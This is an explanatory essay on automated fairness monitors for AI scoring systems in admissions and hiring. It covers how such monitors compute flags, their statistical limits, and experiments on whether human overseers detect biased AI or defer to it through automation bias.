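# Do Automated Fairness Monitors Help Human Decision-Makers or Create Automation Bias?

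## What is a fairness monitor, and what could go wrong when people use one?

A fairness monitor is software that checks decisions about people for unfair treatment while a system is in use. Organisations use AI systems to score people who apply for loans, visas, jobs and university places. The monitor raises a flag to signal that a particular decision, or a pattern of decisions, may be unfair. The overseer is the person who sees both the score and the flag and can change the decision. Few experiments have directly tested whether flags improve overseers' judgement.

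Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe an invented case in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*. A large university uses a program to score applicants to its computer science PhD programme on the rank of their last university, their grade average and the result of a subject test. An employee, Unica, has to reject everyone who scores below a cut-off unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. The monitor flags three of the 4,096 applicants, including Alexa, who scored below the cut-off. Beside the flag, it shows Unica an imaginary applicant who matches Alexa except that he attended the university ranked one place *below* hers. His score would have got him through. Unica looks into the two universities and finds that most students at Alexa's are people of colour, while most at the other are not. She now has good reason to think that the program has treated Alexa unfairly,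 and some reason to suspect racial discrimination.

Unica's tool is a case monitor, which examines one output of the AI at a time. A group monitor compares results over many decisions and can show, for example, that women are getting through less often than men. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, assigns group monitoring to a different part of the organisation. Someone in Unica's position can stop a single bad output before it does harm, but group fairness can only be assessed from data that build up over days or weeks, and the usual remedy is to retrain or redesign the system. The two kinds of monitoring can overlap, since Biewer and colleagues suggest logging the case monitor's results and checking later whether some groups receive more flags than others.

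Other software checks the human. It could record Unica's decisions and show her that she overrides low scores more often for men than for women with similar files. The monitor in the admissions case would not detect this, because it checks only for unfairness that the scoring program introduces.

### What counts as unfair

A monitor needs a definition of unfairness, and the common definitions conflict. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. If a firm interviews 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, it misses parity by ten percentage points. The four-fifths rule requires each group's rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is 67 percent of the men's, so a monitor using this rule would raise a flag. It would not raise one if the firm interviewed 24 women.

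The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is now uncertain. On October 16, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House's regulatory review office a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The Justice Department had already concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Whatever happens to the guidelines, employers can still face claims over unequal effects under the civil rights statute itself, and software can still compute the ratio. But the Justice Department's objection is also relevant to monitors, because a flag about a gap does not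 show what caused it, and an overseer who closes the gap by favouring applicants from one group is treating individuals according to their group.

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Biewer and colleagues put it as an inequality. For any applicant *a* and any comparison applicant *b*,

*d*(score of *a*, score of *b*) ≤ *f*(*D*(*a*, *b*)),

where *D* measures how different the two applicants are, *d* measures how different their scores are, and *f* fixes how large a gap in scores a given difference between applicants can justify. In their toy hiring example, two candidates have identical marks apart from a skills mark of 0.20 against 0.13, yet their overall scores are 0.67 and 0.49. The example's *f* allows candidates this similar to differ by about 0.13. They differ by 0.18, so the case breaks the rule. Obviously a great deal hangs on *D* and *f*. Somebody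 has to decide which applicants are alike, and Biewer and colleagues offer no default, because the right choice depends so heavily on the context.

Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the other. A college that admitted the top 30 percent of its male applicants by test score, and 30 percent of its female applicants by lottery, would satisfy demographic parity. But it would admit some women and reject others with nearly identical records.

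Deleting gender or race from the data does not guarantee fairness either, because the data can still contain proxy features, which are items that stand in for a protected trait. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants from one college are women, compared with 30 of 100 from another. A five-point penalty for attending the first college falls on 90 women and 10 men, even though the system never receives anyone's gender. Alexa's university may have been a proxy for race in the same way.

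### Why a person makes the decision

Biewer and colleagues argue against connecting the monitor to the university's scoring program so that it corrects every flagged score automatically. They define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason. Software can establish that the treatment was unequal, but whether a reason justifies it is usually hard to formalise, so they leave that judgment to a person.

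Unica's two other flags lead to different outcomes. John has an average score, and his constructed counterpart scored much lower. His file shows an infamous online university, a grade average of 1.8 and 13 percent on the subject test, so Unica decides that the program overrated him and rejects him. Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart has a middling one. Unica suspects that the program overrated him too, but he would have got through anyway, so nothing changes. Across the three cases, the same signal led to a possible rescue, a rejection and no action, and Unica had to read the files to find out which was right. She also has to notice when the monitor has constructed a counterpart who could not plausibly exist. Biewer and colleagues accept some of these false alarms in order to miss fewer unfair cases, because they assume that a competent overseer will recognise them.

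The example depends heavily on that assumption. Unica looks up the make-up of two universities, which neither the score nor the flag included, and she seems to have unlimited time. She is also fictional. Biewer and colleagues call their example a toy and planned to test the monitor on people making hiring decisions. The example illustrates what a good overseer could do with a flag, but it isn't evidence of how real overseers behave.

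The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), writing about automated decisions in general, warned that adding a human does not inherently ensure better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability for what the system does. An overseer who adds nothing can even do harm by giving people misplaced comfort. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists and other researchers for general readers, points to a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI decisions when a human takes part.

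### Hopes and fears

Supporters of monitors hope they will help people direct their attention. Nobody can read 4,096 files closely, and a flag shows Unica where to look. Biewer and colleagues connect this with situation awareness, the human-factors term for noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. They expect a flag to prompt at least a check of the output in question, and think an overseer might learn with experience to predict where the scoring program goes wrong. They also hope for better-founded trust, with Unica relying on the program where it is reliable and rejecting its output where it is not. Finally, it seems wrong to hold Unica responsible for unfair rejections if she could not have known they were unfair, and the monitor gives her some means of knowing.

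People worry that a busy decision-maker may accept a monitor's flags without thinking, take the absence of a flag as proof that a decision is fair, or stop paying attention to flags altogether.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, concludes that this tendency persists with new AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The report's examples come from areas such as aviation and medical diagnosis, so applying the idea to fairness flags is an inference.

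Using a fairness monitor can lead to two kinds of mistake. *Automation*, psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, describes an omission error as missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated signal, either without checking it against other information or despite that information. Unica makes an omission error if she lets an unfair score stand because the monitor didn't flag it, and a commission error if she overturns a fair score because the monitor flagged it.

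In an experiment by Skitka, 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid that prompted them and some without. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though their gauges or map contradicted it and they knew those instruments were always accurate. We can't tell from the error counts whether they overlooked the contradiction or noticed it and sided with the aid. They made these errors even though they judged the aid to be *less* reliable than it was. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so an aid can improve performance overall and cause new errors at the same time. It is unclear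 how far this carries over to fairness, partly because Unica has no infallible gauge to consult.

Two broader terms are over-reliance, which is following automated advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software for security flaws, draws on older human-factors research in which false alarms are a common cause of disuse, meaning neglect of an aid that could help. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer alerts in health care, argued that the label "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people err and so lead to the wrong remedy, such as more training. An overseer who misses an unflagged case may trust the monitor too much, or the case may have been so hard that she would have missed it anyway.

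### Two systems to trust

Unica's position also differs from that of Skitka's students because she receives advice from two automated systems, the scoring program and the monitor, and she can trust either of them too much. If the flag on Alexa is right and Unica leaves the low score alone, she has over-relied on the program and under-relied on the monitor. If the flag is wrong and she overturns the score, she has over-relied on the monitor and under-relied on the program. An experiment on monitors therefore has to specify which system people relied on, because a finding that "people over-relied on the AI" could mean either of these opposite errors.

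The worst situation is when both systems fail together. The program produces a biased score and the monitor raises no flag, so the score appears to have been checked. Biewer and colleagues warn against this impression, because their monitor searches for a counterexample for a limited time, and a failed search does not prove that the score is fair. Much unfairness is also outside the monitor's scope. For example, if teachers have marked women's coursework down, the women's grade averages enter the program too low. Applicants with equal averages still get equal scores, so a case monitor that compares them has nothing to flag. When the monitor raises no flag, the person overseeing the program has one more reason not to check for bias. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes how the person overseeing a biased hiring algorithm may pass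 its bias on or make it worse.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose the university installs the monitor and Unica starts objecting to twice as many scores. She may have become better at spotting unfairness, or just more willing to object. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person or monitor tells unfair decisions from fair ones, regardless of how readily they object. The response threshold, written c, is how much evidence a person or monitor needs before calling a decision unfair. If Unica's threshold falls and her sensitivity stays the same, she will catch more unfair scores but also overturn more fair ones.

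Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured sensitivity and threshold in people who had no monitor to help them. Participants learned a merit rule for pay rises, then reviewed decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged any they suspected of gender bias. They were more suspicious of decisions that denied someone a rise than of decisions that granted one. This was mostly because they had a lower threshold, meaning they demanded less evidence, when the outcome was harmful, and only slightly because their sensitivity differed. A monitor could easily lower its users' threshold too.

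To detect this, a trial has to include fair decisions as well as unfair ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a memory test that shows only faces seen earlier. Someone with no memory of them can get a perfect score by answering "yes" every time. Similarly, an overseer who objected to everything would score perfectly in a trial with only unfair decisions.

Measuring how well unfairness is detected also requires choosing a standard of fairness first, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. By the standard of individual fairness, flagging Alexa's score is a correct detection. Demographic parity does not apply to a single applicant, so a monitor built on it would not have raised an alert about her case unless rejections had accumulated across her group.

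## How does a monitor decide to raise a flag, and how often is the flag right?

The university's monitor flagged Alexa after constructing an imaginary applicant with nearly the same file and a much better score. Biewer and colleagues published each step of the search procedure, which determines what a flag can establish.

### Searching for a counterpart

The search starts from Alexa's own file. The monitor makes an altered copy, perhaps with a different university or a higher test mark, and runs it through the scoring program as if a second person had applied. It then computes

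*f*(*D*) − *d*

which is the rule for individual fairness written as a subtraction: the largest gap in scores that the rule permits for files that far apart, minus the actual gap. The result is positive if the gap is within the limit and negative if the gap exceeds it. The monitor keeps the lowest result so far, alters the copy again and repeats until its time runs out.

If a new copy gives a lower result, the search continues from that copy. If the result is higher, the search sometimes continues from there anyway, but the higher the result, the less likely this is. Engineers call this simulated annealing. Without it, the search could settle on a mildly suspicious copy and never reach a much more suspicious one further away.

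Finally, the monitor divides the lowest result by the limit:

score = (*f*(*D*) − *d*) ÷ *f*(*D*)

The monitor raises a flag when the score is negative, which means the gap between two applicants exceeds the limit. The score is the limit minus the gap, divided by the limit. If the rule permits a gap of 5 points and the monitor finds a gap of 15, the score is (5 − 15) ÷ 5 = −2, meaning the gap is three times the limit. In general, a score of −*n* means that the gap is *n* + 1 times the limit. A gap of 4 points would score 0.2, and no gap would score 1.

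Dividing by the limit makes scores comparable between applicants, since exceeding a limit by 10 points is more serious when the limit is 5 than when it is 50. But the monitor divides only after it has picked the counterpart that exceeds its limit by the most points. If one counterpart has a limit of 5 and a gap of 15, and another has a limit of 20 and a gap of 35, the monitor reports the second, with a score of −0.75, although the first would have scored −2. An overseer who reads the most negative scores first could therefore start with the wrong files.

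The monitor compares Alexa with imaginary counterparts because the other 4,095 people who applied that year may not include anyone with a similar file. Without a similar file to compare with hers, it couldn't detect unfair treatment by the program.

A negative score alone doesn't show whether the program was too harsh, as with Alexa, or too generous, as with John and Eugene, because *d* measures only the size of the gap. Unica learns the direction from the counterpart's result. Biewer and colleagues add that the response should depend on the number of flags. Three flags among thousands of applicants warrant a look at those three files. If there were hundreds of flags, they think Unica should make sure the university stops using the program until somebody knows why.

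Biewer and colleagues have tried this kind of search on real data, though not on decisions about people. They looked for driving patterns that would make a diesel car emit far more nitrogen oxides than it does in the official test. For a 2020 Audi A6, the search found a pattern with predicted emissions 8 milligrams per kilometre over the limit they had set. For the 2021 model, 100 runs found none. The predictions were based on recorded trips, and nobody had yet driven the pattern to confirm them.

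### What a negative score proves

Anyone who doubts a flag can run both files through the scoring program and compare the results. If the gap exceeds the limit, the program has broken the rule. A positive score is much weaker evidence, because the search has a time limit and may miss a violation. With 300 universities, grade averages from 0.0 to 4.0 in tenths and test marks from 0 to 100, there are about 1.2 million possible files, and a fast program could score them all. Each further item of data multiplies that number, so checking every possible file is impractical for a program that reads a whole CV. An interface that displayed the word "fair" beside a positive score would therefore mislead its users.

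Even a negative score proves only that the program broke the rule somebody chose. That rule consists of *D* and *f*, and both reflect opinions about fairness.

In Biewer and colleagues' toy hiring program, the outputs for two candidates with skills marks of 0.20 and 0.13 differ by 0.18. Their *f* permits a gap of about 0.126, so the monitor's score is −0.43 and it raises a flag. A simpler rule they also consider limits the gap to 6.7 times the distance between the candidates. That rule permits a gap of 0.21, so the score is about 0.14 and the monitor doesn't raise a flag.

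The figure of 6.7 comes from another version of the program, in which marks of 0.20 and 0.19 lead to overall scores of 0.53 and 0.50. Biewer and colleagues consider this small jump normal and therefore fair, and a simple multiple has to be as high as 6.7 to allow it. They prefer their own *f* because it can allow small jumps while forbidding large ones. Their preference seems reasonable, but a candidate who lost a job over those 0.03 points might not call the jump fair, and calculation can't settle that disagreement.

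Choosing *D* is at least as hard. The toy example weights a candidate's five marks equally, so a given difference in personality counts as much as the same difference in education. In Alexa's case, the monitor can raise a flag only if *D* treats neighbouring places in the university ranking as nearly the same. If the university had decided that each place was a large difference, the rule would have permitted a large gap in scores and Alexa's score would have passed. This is true even though the program preferred the applicant from the lower-ranked university, because *D* measures how far apart two candidates are, not which one ranks higher. Biewer and colleagues build on a definition of individual fairness by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which assumes a perfect measure of how alike two people are. Dwork and colleagues concede that any real measure is at best an approximation.

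### Flags about groups

Group monitors count decisions, so they don't need a counterpart. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which an organisation writes its fairness rule as a single line. For demographic parity, the rule triggers a warning whenever the two groups' rates of favourable decisions differ by more than a tolerance, ε. After each new decision, the tool updates its counts, recalculates both rates and checks the rule again.

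The organisation also chooses how far back to count decisions. The full history gives the steadiest rates, but if a program became unfair last week, an average over three years will barely change. A shorter window shows the change sooner, but it contains fewer decisions, so its rates vary more by chance.

Chance matters most at the start, when a monitor has few decisions to compare. Suppose a firm's first two male applicants get interviews and its first two female applicants don't. The gap in interview rates is 100 percentage points, which would trigger a warning under any sensible tolerance. To avoid this, Baumeister and colleagues let users blend each rate with a prior, which is a guess about the rate before any data arrive. If the firm guesses 30 percent and gives the guess the weight of 20 imaginary applicants, the men's rate becomes 8 out of 22 and the women's 6 out of 22, so the gap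 shrinks to 9 points. The guess loses influence as real applicants accumulate. But if the firm is turning women away, the blending delays the warning.

Baumeister and colleagues tried the tool on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions from December 2025, which platforms of its size must report to an EU database. Every day that month, software alone handled more than 90 percent of the reported decisions on Italian and English content. For German, the share often fell below 80 percent and then approached 100 percent at weekends. The researchers suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators. The tool detected the difference, but its output can't confirm that explanation or show whether anyone was worse off.

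A responsible group monitor also reports how uncertain its estimate is. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, give a formula for the margin of error:

margin = √( σ² ÷ 2*t* × ln(2 ÷ δ) )

Here *t* is the number of observations, δ is the chance of error that the user accepts, and σ is the width of the range of possible answers. Each observation is a pair of decisions, one from each group. The gap between the two groups' rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so σ is 2.

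The firm that interviewed 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has 100 pairs. With δ at 5 percent, the margin of error is 27 percentage points. The monitor estimates a gap of 10 points in the men's favour, but the true gap could be anywhere from 37 points in the men's favour to 17 in the women's. Shrinking the margin to 10 points would take about 740 applicants from each group, and shrinking it to 5 points would take four times as many. This formula is cautious because it holds whatever the true rates are. The usual textbook approximation gives a margin of about 12 points, so the true gap could still be zero. Yet a monitor that applied the four-fifths rule without a margin of error would raise a flag.

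Repeated checks create another source of false alarms. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees. A pointwise guarantee keeps the chance of error small at each report, so over an endless run the monitor will almost surely be wrong at least once. A uniform guarantee keeps the chance of any error small over the whole run. If a perfectly fair firm tests a fresh batch of decisions every month, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 20 months. The uniform guarantee prevents this but needs wider margins, roughly double at 100 pairs in Henzinger and colleagues' formulas.

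When a monitor can't observe everything behind the decisions, proving that its estimate is accurate can take an impractical amount of data, even if the estimate is already good. Henzinger and colleagues simulated a bank whose monitor saw each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score. After about 700 million steps, the running estimate had nearly settled, but the guaranteed margin of error was still wide enough to include every possible value. They calculated that guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 on demographic parity would take about a trillion observations. Most of that number comes from a very pessimistic assumption about how slowly the effect of the lending process's starting point fades, and they expect a better assumption to reduce it greatly.

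Real employers have the opposite problem of too few applicants. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, built a fairness dashboard with a large European job platform and ran it on 1,778,532 applications for 8,429 job offers, an average of 211 per offer. The dashboard covers gender and three age bands, so an average offer has about 35 applicants in each combination of gender and age if they divide evenly. If the true interview rate were 30 percent, the textbook margin of error for a group of 35 would be about 15 percentage points either way. Many groups will be smaller, because candidates choose whether to give their age and gender. EU law also restricts the use of data on traits such as ethnicity, so a monitor of ethnic gaps would depend on applicants who volunteer that information, and they may differ from those who decline.

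He and colleagues therefore want monitors to specify a minimum number of candidates and show a margin of error beside each figure. They give no universal minimum because the right number depends on the job and the measure. Combining offers produces larger samples but can hide unfairness. Suppose a firm has one department with 900 applicants and no gap, and three departments with 30 applicants each and a gap of 20 points. The average gap is 1.8 points if the departments are weighted by size and 15 if they are weighted equally. A monitor with a tolerance of 5 points would raise a flag only for the second average. He and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

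The platform's team also found thresholds so hard to set that it couldn't yet use the dashboard as an automatic alarm. He and colleagues suggest treating a crossed threshold as a sign of risk rather than a finding of discrimination. Under EU law, a gap can be lawful if the employer has a legitimate aim and pursues it proportionately, and a court can find discrimination even when the chosen metric looks fine.

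### How many flags are right

Research on these monitors tests whether the software runs quickly and calculates correctly, but doesn't measure how often an overseer who investigated a flag would find real unfairness.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are unfair. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the 50 unfair decisions and 10 percent of the 950 fair ones raises 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so about 30 percent of its flags are right. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the monitor classifies most decisions of each kind correctly, because fair decisions greatly outnumber unfair ones.

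The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all decisions that are unfair. If only 5 of the 1,000 decisions were unfair, the same monitor would raise about 104 flags and 4 would be right. If 200 were unfair, it would raise 240 and 160 would be right. So when an organisation fixes its scoring program, a smaller share of its monitor's flags will be right, even though the monitor has not changed.

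Suppose three hypothetical overseers review the original 1,000 decisions. Ada accepts every flag. Chen checks each flag and upholds 70 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Nora has no monitor and reads every file, catching half of the unfair decisions and wrongly overturning 12 percent of the fair ones.

| Overseer | Unfair decisions corrected (of 50) | Fair decisions overturned (of 950) | d′ | c |
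|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, accepts every flag | 40 | 95 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Chen, checks each flag | 28 | 19 | 2.20 | 0.95 |
| Nora, no monitor | 25 | 114 | 1.17 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are the sensitivity and the response threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate them as

d′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

c = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of unfair decisions that the overseer corrects and *F* is the share of fair decisions that the overseer overturns. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Ada, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.10) is −1.28. The difference between them is 2.12, and half their sum with the sign reversed is 0.22. A d′ of zero means that someone can't tell unfair decisions from fair ones at all. A positive c means that they are reluctant to object, and a negative c that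 they object readily.

Ada's numbers are the same as the monitor's, so the organisation could automate her role. Even so, she corrects more unfair decisions than Nora and overturns fewer fair ones, so an overseer with extreme automation bias can still do better than one working alone. This result depends on Nora's invented success rate, and a more accurate reader working alone could reverse it.

Chen makes 41 mistakes, counting both the unfair decisions he misses and the fair ones he overturns, while Ada makes 105. His sensitivity (d′) is only slightly higher than hers, and nearly all of his advantage comes from his higher threshold for overturning a decision. Someone with Ada's sensitivity and Chen's threshold would make about 44 mistakes. A high threshold is a good policy when 95 percent of decisions are fair.

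Chen also leaves 22 unfair decisions standing, compared with Ada's 10. He misses ten because the monitor never flagged them and he reads only flagged files, and the other twelve because he dismissed correct flags. Better monitoring would help with the first group, and better checking with the second. Compared with Ada, he misses 12 more unfair decisions but overturns 76 fewer fair ones. If missing an unfair decision is more than about six times as bad as overturning a fair one, Ada's blind acceptance of flags does less harm.

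Counting total mistakes can also make someone who does nothing look accurate. A person who approved all 1,000 decisions without reading them would make only 50 mistakes, fewer than Ada or Nora. Any trial of a monitor in a setting where unfairness is rare therefore has to report the two kinds of mistake separately.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Benk and Miller observe that studies of AI advice often measure people's accuracy or how often they agree with the AI. Neither is a good measure of automation bias, because agreeing with a correct flag is not a bias.

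Chen upholds 47 of the 135 flags, so he agrees with the monitor 35 percent of the time. If he moves to an office where half of the 1,000 decisions are unfair, the same monitor raises 450 flags, of which 400 are right. Chen still upholds 70 percent of the right flags and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so he now upholds 290 flags, or 64 percent. His agreement rate has nearly doubled, although he judges each flag exactly as he did before. A researcher who used that rate to measure reliance would wrongly conclude that he had started to trust the monitor far more.

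Two overseers with the same agreement rate can also differ greatly in ability. An overseer who upheld 47 of the original 135 flags at random would match Chen's 35 percent, but about 14 of those 47 would be right, compared with 28 for Chen. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which flags were right and count how often each person upholds the right ones and the wrong ones.

An experiment by Benk and Miller suggests that this is a practical concern. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. Some participants had no help. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

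Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. It was 1.16 for people without help, 0.19 lower for those with a plain recommendation, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without help, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds.

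Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", which may be too strong. People without recommendations were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and people with them were still reluctant, but less so. The experiment shows that advice can change how much evidence people demand, but not that this change made their decisions worse. It also used word puzzles, so applying the result to fairness flags is an inference. Overseers would likely need less evidence to call a decision unfair once a monitor had flagged it, which would be harmful if most of the monitor's flags were wrong.

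The same difficulty arises in court. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that a single decision will rarely prove that the bias occurred. If Ada accepts one wrong flag, she may have trusted the monitor blindly, or she may have read the file carefully and made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could, for example, use the time stamps on an overseer's decisions to check whether she had enough time to read the files.

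### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these calculations assume that we know which 50 decisions were unfair. The author of an invented example can decide that, but organisations rarely have what *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) calls a gold standard, a label that shows what the correct decision would have been.

Sometimes a monitor must wait for the outcome it needs to judge fairness. Baumeister and colleagues tested their tool on records from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will reoffend. They used a rule called equalized odds, which requires the program's rates of correct and mistaken high-risk predictions to be about equal across groups, so the monitor had to check whether each person reoffended within two years. In hiring, waiting doesn't help much, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. To compare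 how qualified candidates from different groups fared, He and colleagues needed to know who was qualified. Nobody could judge that by hand for thousands of job offers, so they used a matching algorithm's scores instead. They acknowledge that this may bias the definition of "qualified", in which case the monitor would be using one program's biased scores to check another program's fairness.

Researchers can avoid the problem in a laboratory by defining the right answer themselves. In the pay-rise experiment by Jakob and colleagues, the participants learned a merit rule, so it was clear which decisions had broken it. This is a sensible way to study whether people can detect breaches of a rule, but it can't show whether they would recognise unfairness in an office where colleagues disagree about what the rule should be.

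People who know all the facts of a case can still disagree about whether it was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring system uses the four-fifths rule as its standard. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below four-fifths, so the provider's standard indicates unfairness. The employer may look at the same figures and decide that the process was fair, which is understandable because one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. A flag in this case would be a hit by the provider's standard and a false alarm by the employer's.

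Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer isn't bound by the provider's number and should consider EU non-discrimination law instead. That law relies more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics, so it doesn't give the overseer a ready answer either. For court decisions, they argue, no independent answer exists, because the outcome of one legal procedure can only be assessed through another.

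This disagreement affects any measurement of how well overseers perform. Suppose a second panel of experts reviews Chen's 1,000 decisions and concludes that 20 of the 50 first judged unfair were fair, including 15 of the 28 that he corrected. By the panel's standard, he caught 13 of 30 unfair decisions and wrongly overturned 34 of 970 fair ones. His d′ for the same decisions falls from 2.20 to 1.64.

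## Do people notice a discriminatory AI without a monitor?

A fairness monitor is worth installing only if overseers do better with it than without it. To measure how well they do without one, researchers can build a known bias into an AI and see whether people catch it. Other researchers have studied recruiters and social workers who use skewed software in their jobs. None of these people had a monitor, so their results are a baseline for judging one.

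### Spotting a biased hiring tool

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) is the most direct test of whether people notice a discriminatory AI. In this German-language experiment, 260 people, most with no experience in human resources, were asked to help fill two jobs. For each job, they saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, a name, a short career history and a score out of 100 that supposedly came from a hiring algorithm. They could change any score with a slider.

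The applicants came in four pairs with equal qualifications. In two pairs, one man appeared to be German and the other to have a Turkish background. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair. For the other half, the tool scored each Turkish applicant ten points below his German counterpart and included no Turkish applicants in its final selection.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the algorithm's decisions had been biased in favour of German applicants. In the group with the biased tool, 54 of 130 people said yes. The other 76, about 58 percent, missed the bias even though they had encountered it in both rounds and the question described it. In the group with the unbiased tool, 15 of 130 people also said yes. If the same proportion of the first group would have said yes whatever they saw, only about a third of that group had detected the bias.

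These answers give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.98 and a response threshold (c) of 0.71. The monitor in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions had a d′ of 2.12. The comparison is loose because the participants judged a whole session, while a monitor checks each decision. But a fairly ordinary monitor could be better than these participants at detecting discrimination.

The participants were better at correcting scores than at reporting the bias. Judging by the averages for the four German–Turkish pairs, people with the biased tool closed about six points of the ten-point gap. People with the unbiased tool also moved scores in the Turkish applicants' favour, by one or two points, so not all of the six points were a response to the bias. Those who changed the scores most were no more likely to report a bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that people may have seen that a score didn't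 fit a career history without noticing a pattern in these mismatches. If so, a monitor could help even overseers who already correct individual mistakes, by showing them what the mistakes have in common.

### Following biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment at the University of Washington on how closely people's choices follow a biased AI. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants believed the researchers were testing whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time.

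In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, and their names and student organisations signalled their race. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other.

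Everyone did the first round without AI. In the next three rounds, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one candidate of each race, and the severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on their measurements of how often three real language models preferred White candidates when ranking résumés. Some participants saw an AI with the same degree of bias against White candidates.

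| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favours White candidates | High-status jobs: people do | Low-status jobs: AI favours White candidates | Low-status jobs: people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
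| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

With neutral or moderately biased recommendations, people's choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's. With severely biased ones, they differed by 9 to 15 percentage points, but this may not mean that people noticed the bias. When an AI favours White candidates every time, anyone who ignores it and chooses independently can only lower the share of White candidates chosen.

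The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who couldn't separate them could follow the AI's recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore shows how readily people follow a biased AI when nothing in the files contradicts it. It doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because an AI told them to. Participants also didn't always pay attention, and the researchers excluded the 15 percent of rounds in which they chose the unqualified candidate.

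Previous hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, and stated beliefs about race made no detectable difference. Neither did scores on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone links race with social status. People's opinion of the recommendations did matter, but not reliably. Participants who called them unimportant shifted their choices by only 4 percent on average when a severely biased AI matched the usual stereotype, with White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones. They shifted by 49 percent when the same degree of bias went against the stereotype. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination.

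Taking the implicit association test before screening résumés, instead of afterwards, appeared to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13 percent, such as choosing Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. However, none of the direct comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant, which weakens this evidence. The effect also depended on the status of the job and not on what the AI recommended, so the test may have changed how people thought about race and jobs without making them better at resisting a biased AI.

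### Knowing about the bias and leaving it alone

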